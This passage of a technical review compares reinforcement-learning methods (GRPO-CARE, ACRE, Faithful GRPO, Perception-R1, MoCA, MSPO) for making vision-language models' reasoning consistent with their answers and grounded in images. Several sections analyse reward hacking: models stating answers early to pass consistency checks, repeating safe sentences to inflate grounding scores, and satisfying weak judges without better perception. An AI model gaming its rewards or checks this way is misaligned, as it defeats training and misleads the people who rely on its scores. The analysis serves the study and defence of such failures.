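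Kancheti and colleagues, whose own method treats consistency as a constraint on training, found that 26% of responses were inconsistent after GRPO that rewarded only the answer. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), answer accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, while a stricter score that also depends on the reasoning peaked at 51.2% early in training and then fell to 47.4%. In *PuzzleCraft* (Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2025), consistency rose early in training on visual puzzles and later drifted down. Nearly all of these results come from Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

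### When they disagree, which one is right?

Response C in the cup example has right reasoning and a wrong answer. A fifth response to the photograph, E, could have wrong reasoning and a right answer, with the reasoning "Three red, one blue; 3 − 1 = 2" and the answer 1. Huang and colleagues examined how Video-R1-7B, an earlier GRPO-trained model, responded to the MMVU questions. They found right reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses, and wrong reasoning with a right answer in 2.5%.

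Cao and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the answer was usually right when it disagreed with the reasoning. On their puzzles, 12.9% of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses had a right answer that did not match the reasoning, and only 3.6% had a wrong answer that did not match. The tasks may account for the difference, since a model can sometimes guess a visual pattern without being able to explain it, while MMVU questions need knowledge that may be easier to use in text. Unlike Cao's models, Video-R1 had also been trained to imitate long reasoning before its reinforcement learning.

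The effect of a consistency reward depends on whether a model's reasoning or its answer is more often right. If the reasoning is more often right, the model gets more accurate when its answer follows its reasoning. If the answer is more often right, the model can become consistent by improving its reasoning, rewriting the reasoning to fit the answer, or giving up right answers, and only the first is an improvement.

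### GRPO-CARE's bonus

GRPO-CARE keeps a second copy of the model, the reference model, and updates it slowly so that it can inherit improvements without following every fluctuation. Every ten training steps, the copy's parameters become 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the current model's. After 1,000 steps, the length of Chen and colleagues' run on general video data, the original parameters would still make up about 61% of the mixture.

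For each question, training then runs as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of responses, and each gets the usual reward for a right answer and the right format.
2. Only responses with the right answer go on. (The rule is that accuracy must be at least the group's average and at least 0.1, so if every response is wrong, none qualifies.)
3. The reference model gets the video, the question and a response's reasoning. The probability it gives to that response's answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, is the response's likelihood. Any value above 0.95 counts as 0.95.
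4. A response earns a bonus of 0.5 if its likelihood is no more than 0.01 below the average for the right responses in its group.

Written out, with $r_{\text{acc}}$ and $r_{\text{fmt}}$ for the usual rewards, $\tilde p$ for the capped likelihood and $\bar p$ for its average over the right responses, the reward is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.5 \, r_{\text{acc}} \cdot [\,\tilde p \ge \bar p - 0.01\,]$$

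where the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary GRPO advantage follows from these totals. Chen and colleagues also drop the penalty that holds the model near its starting point, because they think it restricts the reasoning too much.

This example uses a group of four responses to the cups question: A (sound), B (two miscounts that cancel), D (one miscount, wrong answer) and E. The likelihoods below are invented, and the format reward is left out because all four would receive it.

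| Response | Reasoning leads to | Answer | Likelihood | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GRPO-CARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| D | 2 | 2 | not computed | −1.73 | −1.63 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.58 | 0 |

The average likelihood of the three right responses is 0.68, so A and B earn the bonus and E does not. Ordinary GRPO would reinforce E as strongly as A, whereas GRPO-CARE neither reinforces nor discourages E. B gets the full bonus despite its miscounts, because the bonus depends on whether the reasoning supports the answer.

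Comparing answer likelihoods between peers helps isolate the effect of the reasoning. The reference model can see the video, so it might give the right answer a high probability regardless of the reasoning. But the right responses in a multiple-choice group share the same video, question and answer, so any difference in likelihood must come from their reasoning.

The peer comparison can't distinguish good reasoning from bad when only one response is correct, because that response's likelihood is then the average and it earns the bonus automatically. The bonus also has no effect, since GRPO divides by the standard deviation and a reward of 1.5 among zeros gives the same advantages as a reward of 1 among zeros. GRPO-CARE therefore doesn't reduce the advantage of a single lucky guess on a hard question, which is the case where ordinary GRPO gives bad reasoning its largest advantage.

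Chen and colleagues exclude wrong answers from the bonus so that training does not reinforce reasoning that is consistent but wrong. If all four responses in a group were wrong and two of them still earned the bonus, the rewards would be 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training would then reinforce two coherent mistakes as strongly as it normally reinforces two right answers.

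Cao and colleagues rewarded consistency even when the answer was wrong, using a small text classifier to score whether the reasoning supports the answer. On MathVision, a math benchmark, the share of responses that were consistent and right rose from 9% to 15%, but the share that were consistent and wrong rose from 30% to 54%. Someone reading a wrong answer may still be better off with reasoning that explains it. On a spatial benchmark, they replaced the classifier with GPT-4o-mini. The trained model became more consistent but nearly three points less accurate, and more of its responses were consistent and wrong.

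### GRPO-CARE's results

The table shows accuracy on the three levels of SEED-Bench-R1 and the share of responses that GPT-4.1 judged consistent. All versions start from the same model.

| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Bonus in proportion to likelihood | 56.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
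| Reference model answers again from the reasoning | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

Chen and colleagues report gains of 24.5 points in consistency and 6.7 points in accuracy on the hardest level. Dropping the penalty without adding the bonus accounts for 12.1 points of the consistency gain and 4.6 points of the accuracy gain. The bonus adds the remaining 12.4 points of consistency and 2.1 points of accuracy, which is about 28 more right answers on 1,321 questions. The bonus improves accuracy on all three levels, so I doubt the gain is only noise, but it is much smaller than the reported 6.7 points.

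The version with the best consistency did not have the best accuracy. In it, the reference model reads the reasoning, writes its own answer, and gives a reward if that answer is right. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker accuracy to the randomness of sampling an answer. A model's consistency rate can evidently rise by several points while its accuracy falls.

The model trained on SEED-Bench-R1 beat the untrained one on all six general video benchmarks tested, for example by 66.2% to 60.0% on MMVU, but there is no plain GRPO model trained on the same data to compare it with. In an outside test, Jeddi and colleagues added the released GRPO-CARE code to their own puzzle training. Consistency, as judged by a larger Qwen model, and accuracy on other visual benchmarks both improved.

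### ACRE's shuffled options

ACRE works on multiple-choice questions. After the model reasons about an image or video and picks an option, the training program shuffles the options. It then shows the model the question again, with the same image or video and the reasoning it already wrote, and asks only for a new answer. If the reasoning identifies the right option by its content, the model should pick that option again under its new letter. It may pick a different one if its first answer came from a habit such as preferring C.

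Huang and colleagues add a consistency reward to the usual reward. The last column is based on a reward of 1 for a correct first answer and excludes rewards for format and length.

| First answer | Answer after the shuffle | Consistency reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
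| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

ACRE hardly punishes a right answer with bad reasoning, since a response that is right at first and wrong after the shuffle loses only 0.1. This doesn't quite match Huang and colleagues' description of the reward as high only when both answers agree and are right. In the group of four above, if E's second answer were wrong, its advantage would be +0.48, close to the +0.62 for A and B, while GRPO-CARE would give it zero.

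ACRE does more for the opposite failure, in which sound reasoning is followed by a wrong answer. Suppose C's reasoning leads to 1 but its answer is 2, and the model answers 1 when it is given that reasoning again. In the original group of A, B, C and D, ordinary GRPO gives C and D the same advantage of −1. With ACRE, C gets −0.55 and D, where the model repeats the wrong answer, gets −1.37. Training still discourages C's sound reasoning, but much less than under ordinary GRPO. This is a sensible use of the reward, because right reasoning with a wrong answer was the far more common failure in the paper's own count.

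The experiments with the reward values fit this account. Accuracy on MMVU was 60.8% with plain GRPO and 65.6% with the final values. It was 64.5% when one right answer out of two earned the full 1 instead of 0.9, which removed the extra reward for agreement between right answers. Most of the gain on MMVU therefore doesn't depend on this extra reward. Setting the reward for repeating a wrong answer to zero gave 64.3%, and raising it to 0.5 gave 62.9%.

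They chose the values by accuracy on MMVU, the benchmark where ACRE improves most, so the 65.6% is probably slightly inflated. ACRE also beat plain GRPO there with each of the other values they tried.

| Measure (%) | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After ACRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, MMVU | 61.3 | 60.8 | 65.6 |
| Accuracy, VideoMME | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Accuracy, TempCompass | 69.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
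| Accuracy, MathVista | 68.0 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Accuracy, MathVerse | 45.6 | 46.1 | 48.1 |
| Judged consistent, MMVU | 82.3 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Judged consistent, MathVista | 85.2 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| Same option after shuffle, MMVU | 31.4 | 49.8 | 74.6 |
| Same option after shuffle, VideoMME | 12.5 | 25.6 | 29.6 |
| Same option after shuffle, TempCompass | 5.9 | 10.4 | 17.3 |

ACRE beat plain GRPO by an average of 2.2 points on the three video benchmarks, mostly because of its gain on MMVU, and by 1.5 points on the two math benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues trained on video questions only, ACRE was still ahead by 1.5 points on MathVista and 1.2 on MathVerse, which is some evidence that its advantage isn't limited to the kind of data it was trained on. Because the second answer is only one token long, ACRE needs little extra compute. Training on the video questions took 5.6 GPU hours, compared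 with 4.5 for plain GRPO.

The judged consistency rates are less impressive, because ACRE mostly recovers the consistency that GRPO had lost. Its final rate is 0.5 points above the starting model's on MMVU and 2.3 points above it on MathVista.

In the last three rows, by contrast, plain GRPO roughly doubled the share of answers that survived the shuffle on VideoMME and increased it on the other two benchmarks. Answer-only training therefore lowered the model's judged consistency but raised its shuffle consistency. Before GRPO, the model did very badly on the shuffle test because it had learned to end its reasoning with phrases like "thus the answer is (C)", and it still picked C after the shuffle, when C was a different option. Even after training that directly rewards passing the test, the model fails it on more than 80% of TempCompass questions and 70% of VideoMME questions.

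### Consistency between two questions

*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) uses "consistency" in a different sense, to mean agreement between a model's answers to two logically equivalent questions about the same image. In its example, a model looks at a photograph of a baseball batter. Asked whether the batter has hit the ball, it answers yes. Asked whether the ball is flying towards or away from the batter, it answers "towards", so at least one of the answers must be wrong.

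They had GPT-4.1 write such pairs of questions, with answers, for 5,000 photographs. In GRPO training, each response to one question is paired with a response to the other, and its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + \gamma \, r_{\text{con}}$$

with $r_{\text{acc}}$ equal to 1 for a right answer and $r_{\text{con}}$ equal to 1 if the two answers agree. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so an answer that is right and consistent with its partner earns 1.5, a right answer that contradicts its partner earns 1, a wrong but consistent one earns 0.5, and a wrong and inconsistent one earns 0. Any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives the same order. Above 1, two matching wrong answers would earn more than a right answer with a contradictory partner.

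This reward depends only on the model's answers to two questions. It can detect when the answer changes with the wording, which GRPO-CARE and ACRE can't, but not when the reasoning and answer don't match.

It also rewards agreement between wrong answers, which GRPO-CARE excludes. Jing and colleagues do this because GPT-4.1's answers are often wrong, so a response that counts as wrong may be right, and they want a signal that depends less on the labels. But their implementation still relies on those labels, because it counts two answers as consistent if both match GPT-4.1's answers or both fail to match them. When one of GPT-4.1's two answers is wrong, a model that answers both questions correctly is counted as inconsistent.

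The resulting 7-billion-parameter model answered both questions in a pair correctly 66.8% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the model it was trained from. Most of that gain seems to come from the training questions. In a 3-billion-parameter version, replacing them with 5,000 questions from another dataset cut the score from 64.4% to 41.7%, while lowering $\gamma$ to 0.3 cut it to 60.3%. The paper does not report a run with $\gamma$ at zero, so it isn't clear how much the model would have gained without a consistency reward.

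### Passing the checks without good reasoning

The obvious way to satisfy both GRPO-CARE and ACRE is to state the answer early. If a response opens with "There is clearly one more red cup than blue", the reference model will probably assign "1" a high likelihood whatever follows. Such a response may even score better than careful reasoning that weighs two possible counts before settling on one, because expressing doubt lowers the answer's likelihood. The cap at 0.95 limits this advantage but doesn't remove it when the hesitant response falls below the cap.

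ACRE catches reasoning that ends with "the answer is (C)", because the letter may no longer match after the options are shuffled. It doesn't catch reasoning that ends with "the answer is the red cup", which holds in any order. Some of the rise from 49.8% to 74.6% on MMVU could therefore come from the model learning to name its choice by content instead of by letter, which would be useful but would not be better reasoning.

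Neither paper reports a control for reasoning that states the answer early. One could replace the reasoning with a bare statement of the answer and see whether the reward stays high, or delete every sentence that states the answer and see whether the rest still leads to it. The closest check in either paper used GPT-4.1 as an outside judge of whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer. A strict judge should reject a bare claim, so the rise from 57.9% to 82.4% is evidence that GRPO-CARE did not just teach the model to announce its answer. But a judge may well accept confident, one-sided reasoning. ACRE gives a small bonus to correct responses of moderate length, which discourages one-line reasoning but not long reasoning that begins with the answer.

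Neither check tests whether the reasoning describes the image or video correctly. The reference model in GRPO-CARE and the second pass in ACRE both receive the visual input, but they use it to produce an answer, and no step compares it with the reasoning. B passes both checks. Chen and colleagues suggest that rewarding consistency also makes a model use visual input better, but they infer this from accuracy on video benchmarks and did not check whether the model's descriptions were true.

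Having the image in view could even weaken the checks, because a model may get the second answer from the image without using the reasoning. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, where they made five models that others had trained with reinforcement learning skip their reasoning. Video-R1's accuracy changed by less than one point on each of five benchmarks of spatial questions. When a model can answer about as well without its reasoning, getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that the reasoning led to it, as with UnifiedReward-Think's verdicts.

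ACRE's shuffle results suggest that at least some models do rely on their written reasoning. A model that ignored its text and looked at the image again would have passed the shuffle test easily, but the starting model followed the letter in its own text and failed. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem of a second look at the image because their classifier reads only the question, the reasoning and the answer. The classifier agreed with GPT-5's labels on 87% of held-out examples, though only 81% on math. But its training labels record only whether the conclusion of the reasoning matches the final answer, so it gives no protection against reasoning that names the answer early.

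They also found that a consistency reward can outweigh the reward for correct answers. Late in training, the responses in a group are often all correct or all wrong, so the advantages come entirely from small differences in consistency. Adding the two rewards cut inconsistency from 16.3% to 0.6% on puzzles and from 9.9% to 0.5% on MathVista, but left accuracy below plain GRPO's on three of five benchmarks. Computing a separate advantage for each reward and giving consistency the smaller weight raised accuracy on all five, by four points on MathVision and 0.5 to 1.4 points on the others.

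Another objection is that some inconsistency is useful. Zhao and colleagues gave models a few sentences of wrong reasoning to continue from. The models that most often reached the right answer anyway were also the most inconsistent, because they answered correctly without correcting the text. Training such a model to make its answer follow its reasoning could make it easier to mislead. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model with GRPO and an answer-only reward, accuracy rose but consistency fell. (They call consistency faithfulness, in the looser sense of the word.) Adding a consistency reward restored it. Combining this reward with training on misleading captions and reasoning made training unstable, and the model risked falling back on shortcuts.

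The trade-off may not be inevitable. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy to the same misleading text than the open models, and their reasoning agreed with their answers much more often. Their reasoning often identified the misleading statement and sometimes corrected it, so they could reject the statement without giving answers that contradicted their reasoning.

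## Faithful GRPO: consistency and visual grounding as constraints

Faithful GRPO, which Kancheti and colleagues published in April 2026, rewards visual grounding as well as consistency. GRPO-CARE and ACRE do not compare the reasoning with the picture. "Faithful" here has the looser sense of consistent and grounded.

The task is to answer spatial questions about photographs, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. Kancheti and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and repeated the main experiment with a 3-billion-parameter version. They first trained the model to imitate about 45,000 reasoning traces generated with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. These traces identify parts of the picture by the coordinates of a box around them. They then trained the model with GRPO on about 49,000 multiple-choice questions, about 20,000 of which came with boxes marking the correct regions.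 They tested the finished models on about 6,300 questions from seven benchmarks.

With an answer-only reward, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 training steps, while the share of responses with inconsistent reasoning rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. For a photograph of three giraffes, the model wrote that there were two and then answered three.

### Scoring consistency and grounding

A judge model scores consistency from the question, the reasoning and the answer, without the image. It gives 1 if the answer follows from the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't.

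Grounding has two scores, semantic and spatial. For the semantic score, a program splits the reasoning into sentences and drops those that make no claim about the picture, such as "Let me think". A judge given the picture marks each remaining sentence correct or incorrect, and the score is the share marked correct. Response B, with its two miscounts, would get zero. The spatial score compares the boxes in the reasoning with the annotated ones. A pair of boxes scores higher the more they overlap and lower if their centres or shapes differ. The total is divided by the larger of the two numbers of boxes, so both missing and extra boxes lower the score.

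The judge during training was Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model. GPT-5.4 judged the published results, so the trained model could not score well just by exploiting quirks of the judge it had learned from. The paper reports almost perfect agreement between one automatic scorer and GPT-5 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.997, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but that scorer only decides whether the final answer is right. An appendix refers to a comparison of the grounding judge with human annotations, but the paper does not include that comparison. The consistency and grounding figures therefore depend on GPT-5.4's judgement, which the paper does not validate.

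A model can also raise its semantic score by repeating a safe sentence, which increases its share of true sentences. The judge has conflicting instructions to mark restated claims correct and to skip them. In a sample response from the finished model, four sentences in a row state that there are three giraffes.

### What goes wrong in a single sum

The simplest way to use these scores is to add them to the reward. Kancheti and colleagues tried

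$$R = \tfrac{1}{3} R_{\text{acc}} + \tfrac{1}{3} R_{\text{acc}} R_C + \tfrac{1}{3} R_{\text{fmt}} R_G$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ are the rewards for a right answer and the right format, $R_C$ is consistency and $R_G$ is spatial grounding. A correct response with consistent reasoning but useless boxes scores 2/3. So does a correct response with perfect boxes whose reasoning leads somewhere else. GRPO sees only the total, so it treats the two responses alike although they need opposite corrections. The last term also pays out when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer with perfect boxes scores 1/3, as much as a right answer with inconsistent reasoning and useless boxes.

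They also tried multiplying the rewards, with $R = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{acc}} R_C + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{fmt}} R_G$. A right answer with inconsistent reasoning then earns no more than a wrong one, which may be why accuracy suffered.

Their explanation of the failure is that a score cancels when all the responses in a group share it, as soon happens with the format reward. This is true, but normalising that score separately doesn't help, because its advantages are zero either way. A better argument is that separate normalisation keeps scores that vary a lot from outweighing scores that vary little. Suppose two of four responses are right, and their box scores are all either 0.65 or 0.75. If the scores are added before normalising, the difference in accuracy far outweighs the difference in box scores. If each score is normalised separately, both have the same spread.

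That also has a drawback, because in this example a gap of 0.1 in box quality would count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, even if the gap were mostly noise. *Pref-GRPO* found the same magnification when image generators learned from nearly equal scores. The weight given to each score therefore matters a great deal.

### Separate advantages and moving weights

Faithful GRPO trains as follows.

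1. The model writes five responses to a question. Each gets the ordinary reward for answer and format, and scores for consistency and grounding. Consistency and semantic grounding count only when the answer is right, and spatial grounding only when the question has annotated boxes.
2. Training normalises each signal within the group by itself, a step borrowed from an earlier method called GDPO.
3. The response's advantage is the ordinary advantage plus the others, each times a weight:

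$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \lambda_C A_C + \lambda_S A_S + \lambda_G A_G$$

4. After each batch, every weight moves according to how far the batch average $\bar c$ of its score lies from a target $\tau$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.05\,(\tau - \bar c)$$

The weights start at 1 and must stay between 0 and 5. The targets are 0.95 for consistency and semantic grounding and 0.7 for spatial grounding. For example, the weight on consistency rises by 0.01 if 75% of the right answers in a batch are consistent, and falls by 0.0025 if all of them are.

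The cup example shows what the weights do. All four responses below correctly answer 1, so an answer-only reward gives each an advantage of zero. F is a new response that counts correctly but makes a subtraction error. For simplicity, each response has a single grounding score of 0 or 1.

| Response | Reasoning | Consistent | Grounded | Additive reward | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, consistency weighted 2 |
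| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Three red, two blue; 3 − 2 = 1 | yes | yes | 1 | +2 | +3 |
| B | Four red, three blue; 4 − 3 = 1 | yes | no | 2/3 | 0 | +1 |
| F | Three red, two blue; 3 − 2 = 2 | no | yes | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| E | Three red, one blue; 3 − 1 = 2 | no | no | 1/3 | −2 | −3 |

With equal weights, B and F still tie, because consistency and grounding are equally common in this group. Unequal weights break the tie. If the model has been falling short on consistency, the weight on consistency will have grown, and training will favour B.

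Kancheti and colleagues describe consistency and grounding as hard constraints, but the method increases the pressure to meet them only while a batch average is below target, and the cap of 5 limits that pressure. The finished 7-billion-parameter model averaged 86.0% on semantic grounding across the benchmarks, well short of its 95% training target.

### Accuracy and consistency after training

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Inconsistent responses (%) |
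| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-only GRPO | 65.16 | 26.12 |
| Additive reward | 64.97 | 4.22 |
| Multiplicative reward | 63.47 | 19.61 |
| Separate advantages, consistency only | 66.16 | 0.54 |
| Separate advantages, fixed weights of 1 | 66.32 | 1.11 |
| Faithful GRPO (moving weights) | 67.16 | 1.73 |

The additive reward worked better than the paper suggests. It removed most of the inconsistency and lost 0.2 points of accuracy, too small a difference to be meaningful on 6,300 questions. Separate advantages did improve accuracy, but the comparison isn't direct, because the additive version had no semantic grounding score and no run added consistency alone to a single reward. GRPO-CARE did roughly the latter on video questions and gained accuracy, but Cao and colleagues also got better answers from separate advantages than from a summed reward.

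Adjusting the weights during training added 0.84 points over fixed weights, which could well be due to chance. Adding grounding to consistency raised accuracy by one more point.

More than half of Faithful GRPO's two-point gain over answer-only GRPO comes from one benchmark, MindCube, where the model must combine several views of a scene. Accuracy there rose from 41.7% to 49.3%, and the share of true visual claims rose from 37.3% to 60.1%, so two in five were still false. Accuracy fell slightly on two small benchmarks. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering without reasoning, scored 64.17% overall. Answer-only GRPO gained one point over that, and Faithful GRPO gained three.

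Training rewarded consistency only when the answer was right, but the 1.73% inconsistency rate covers all responses. At that rate, at most about one in twenty wrong answers can have reasoning that points to a different answer. The model evidently became more consistent on wrong answers too, so its reasoning now usually supports them.

### Rewarding the facts a solution needs

Semantic grounding measures how much of what the model writes is true, but not whether it includes the facts needed to solve the problem. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2025) instead rewards the model for reporting those facts.

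They had found that after answer-only training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed mostly because it misread figures. In a sample of its wrong answers, perception errors caused 78% of the failures on MathVista and 76% on MathVerse. They also compared the model's perception on 50 problems before and after training. It changed on only six, four in one direction and two in the other, and they concluded that answer-only training does not significantly improve perception. But with six changes, the result would have been statistically significant only if all six had gone the same way, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement. Chen and colleagues, working on video, thought GRPO mainly improved perception.

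To build the reward, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a set of 2,101 geometry problems and kept its reasoning for the 1,442 problems where they had a usable correct solution. A language model extracted the visual facts from that reasoning, such as "GE = 10", and a manual check found 96% of them accurate. During GRPO, a text-only judge decides which of these facts each response reflects:

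$$r_v = \frac{\text{facts correctly reflected in the response}}{\text{facts on the list}}$$

For the cups, the list might contain "three red cups" and "two blue cups". A would earn 1, E 0.5 and B 0. The total reward is the sum of the perception, accuracy and format rewards. The perception reward made the model repeat itself, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition.

The perception reward raised accuracy by about 1.4 points on average across eight benchmarks, compared with an otherwise identical model trained without it. Varying the reward's weight between 0.1 and 0.9 made little difference. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalisation, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight when responses differ only in their perception reward.

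Weaker judges gave worse models. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored lower than the original on MathVerse (46.1% against 47.4%) and MathVision (24.2% against 25.1%). The perception reward rose quickly early in those runs and then stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned to satisfy the judge without perceiving images more accurately. Replacing the list of facts with a multimodal judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, also lowered accuracy by about two points on average, which Xiao and colleagues again attribute to reward hacking. Faithful GRPO relies on a multimodal judge for semantic grounding. It may be safer because the judge checks one sentence at a time and only right answers earn the reward, but nobody has compared the two designs directly.

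### Dividing the blame for a wrong answer

All these methods still discourage C's correct count along with its wrong answer, because every token in a response gets the same advantage. Wang, Xu and colleagues try to confine the penalty to the part that failed (*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, 2026). Their method, MoCA, instructs the model to put its description of the image in marked recognition blocks and its reasoning in separate blocks.

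A language model that cannot see the picture then receives only the question and the recognition blocks. If it answers correctly, the description counts as sufficient and earns a perception reward of 1. Descriptions over a set length lose reward. The response's total reward is the answer reward plus a weighted perception reward, and its advantage is that total minus the group's mean. If the response's own answer is wrong, the tokens in the recognition blocks get a smaller penalty when the description passed the test and a larger one when it failed.

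The table applies this to the original four responses. It uses two invented numbers, a weight of 0.5 for the perception reward and an adjustment half the size of the advantage.

| Response | Answer | Description passes | Reward | Advantage | Advantage of the description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | right | yes | 1.5 | +0.63 | +0.63 |
| B | right | yes | 1.5 | +0.63 | +0.63 |
| C | wrong | yes | 0.5 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
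| D | wrong | no | 0 | −0.88 | −1.31 |

MoCA handles C and D sensibly, but B passes its test, because a reader told of four red cups and three blue ones will work out that the difference is 1. The test measures whether a description leads to the right answer, and a false description can do that. A model could even pass by writing the answer into the recognition block. Since MoCA adjusts the credit only when the answer is wrong, a right answer reinforces the whole response even if its description failed the test.

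Wang and colleagues checked their text-only scoring model against three annotators on 979 descriptions. The model agreed with the annotators' majority verdict in 86.3% of cases (a kappa of 0.707). When it disagreed, it was more often too strict, failing 90 descriptions that people found sufficient and passing 44 that they found insufficient. However, the annotators, like the model, judged only whether the text was enough to deduce the answer, not whether it was true of the picture.

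On three benchmarks that depend on seeing fine detail, answer-only training averaged 77.4%. Adding the perception reward raised the average to 80.0%, and dividing the blame as well raised it to 82.6%. On three benchmarks of questions about documents, the same three versions averaged 42.3%, 43.7% and 45.5%. In both groups, the perception reward and the division of blame each contributed about half of the gain. On three benchmarks that depend more on reasoning, the full method and answer-only training were within half a point of each other.

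### Separate training signals for the vision encoder

Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, argue that dividing credit among tokens does not separate it among the model's modules. A typical multimodal model has a vision encoder that turns the picture into numerical features, a projector that converts those features into a form the language model accepts, and the language model itself. Training on any token can change all three. If the language model subtracts wrongly, the encoder is penalized even if it read the picture correctly, and a lucky answer reinforces an encoder that misread the picture.

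Their method, MSPO, trains the projector and the language model on final answers, as in ordinary GRPO, and the encoder on a checklist of simple questions about the picture. For the cups, the checklist might ask how many red cups and how many blue cups there are. Cho and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna write such questions for 1,949 geometry problems, leaving out anything that the problem's text already reveals or that requires calculation. The model answers each checklist 12 times, separately from the main problem.

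An attempt earns a positive reward if more than 70% of its answers are right and a negative one otherwise. The reward's size depends on the strength of the evidence. The method first assumes that every level of accuracy is equally likely, then uses the answers to compute the probability $p$ that the model's true accuracy is above 70%, and sets the size to $|2p - 1|$. With two questions, the reward is about +0.31 for two right answers, −0.57 for one and −0.95 for none. MSPO then normalises these rewards within the group and gives the most weight to problems that the model solves about half the time.

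Cho and colleagues tested different ways of assigning the two signals on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The accuracies are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Vision encoder learns from | Projector and language model learn from | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | Answers | 35.20 |
| Nothing (frozen) | Answers | 35.87 |
| Answers and checklist | Answers | 36.13 |
| Answers and checklist | Answers and checklist | 34.00 |
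| Checklist | Answers | 37.21 |

The most interesting result is that the model did slightly better when its encoder was frozen during answer-only training, which fits the claim that answers are a poor signal for training visual perception. Training every part of the model on both signals worked worse than ordinary GRPO.

The differences are small and come from a training run of only 16 steps. Cho and colleagues also varied the 70% threshold and the weight of the checklist signal, testing 35 combinations. All 35 beat ordinary GRPO, but ten scored below the frozen encoder. At 7 billion parameters, MSPO scored 44.0% and GRPO 42.0%. On checklists for unseen problems, the smaller MSPO model gave 175 more correct answers than the next best method, out of about 11,300, so its perception improved only modestly.

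In the same experiments, Perception-R1's reward did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO at both sizes, by 0.4 and 0.7 points. It trained on fewer problems than the other methods, and the short run may not have suited it, but its original gain doesn't appear in every setting. Cho and colleagues left out MoCA because its training code was not available, so there is no direct test of whether it is better to divide credit among tokens or among parts of the model.

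MSPO does not reward the content of the reasoning. The checklist answers are short and have known solutions, so code can grade them without a judge that the model might learn to exploit. But because the content of the reasoning is not rewarded, MSPO does not directly discourage a response like F, which describes the picture correctly and then gives an answer that contradicts its reasoning.

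## Groupwise ranking, rubrics and step scores: grading the reasoning itself

A grader that reads the reasoning step by step could penalise F's faulty subtraction, which MSPO's checklist does not cover. Researchers tried such graders on text-only mathematics before anyone applied GRPO to images, and the early results seemed to conflict.

### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model at DeepMind in two ways on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One version learned to imitate solutions written by people. The other learned from its own solutions that ended in the right answer, regardless of the steps. The two versions got the answer wrong about equally often, on 22.3% and 23.5% of problems. But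 among solutions with right answers, annotators found a faulty step in 11.4% of those from the imitating model and 19.8% of those from the other. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, the second model correctly found that he uses six a day, then doubled it because "there are 2 days in a day".

These rates are rough because the annotators read only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% rate falls to 7.9% if we count only errors that both annotators saw, and rises to 31.7% if we count errors that at least one saw.

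Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with people's judgements of the steps (85%) more often than with the outcomes it had learned to predict (77%). When they trained the answer-only version against this reward model instead of the answers, faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Both figures are for solutions the reward model picked from 96 attempts. They suggest that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, but warn that this may hold only where bad steps rarely lead to right answers, as in mathematics. Multiple-choice questions about pictures do not meet that condition.

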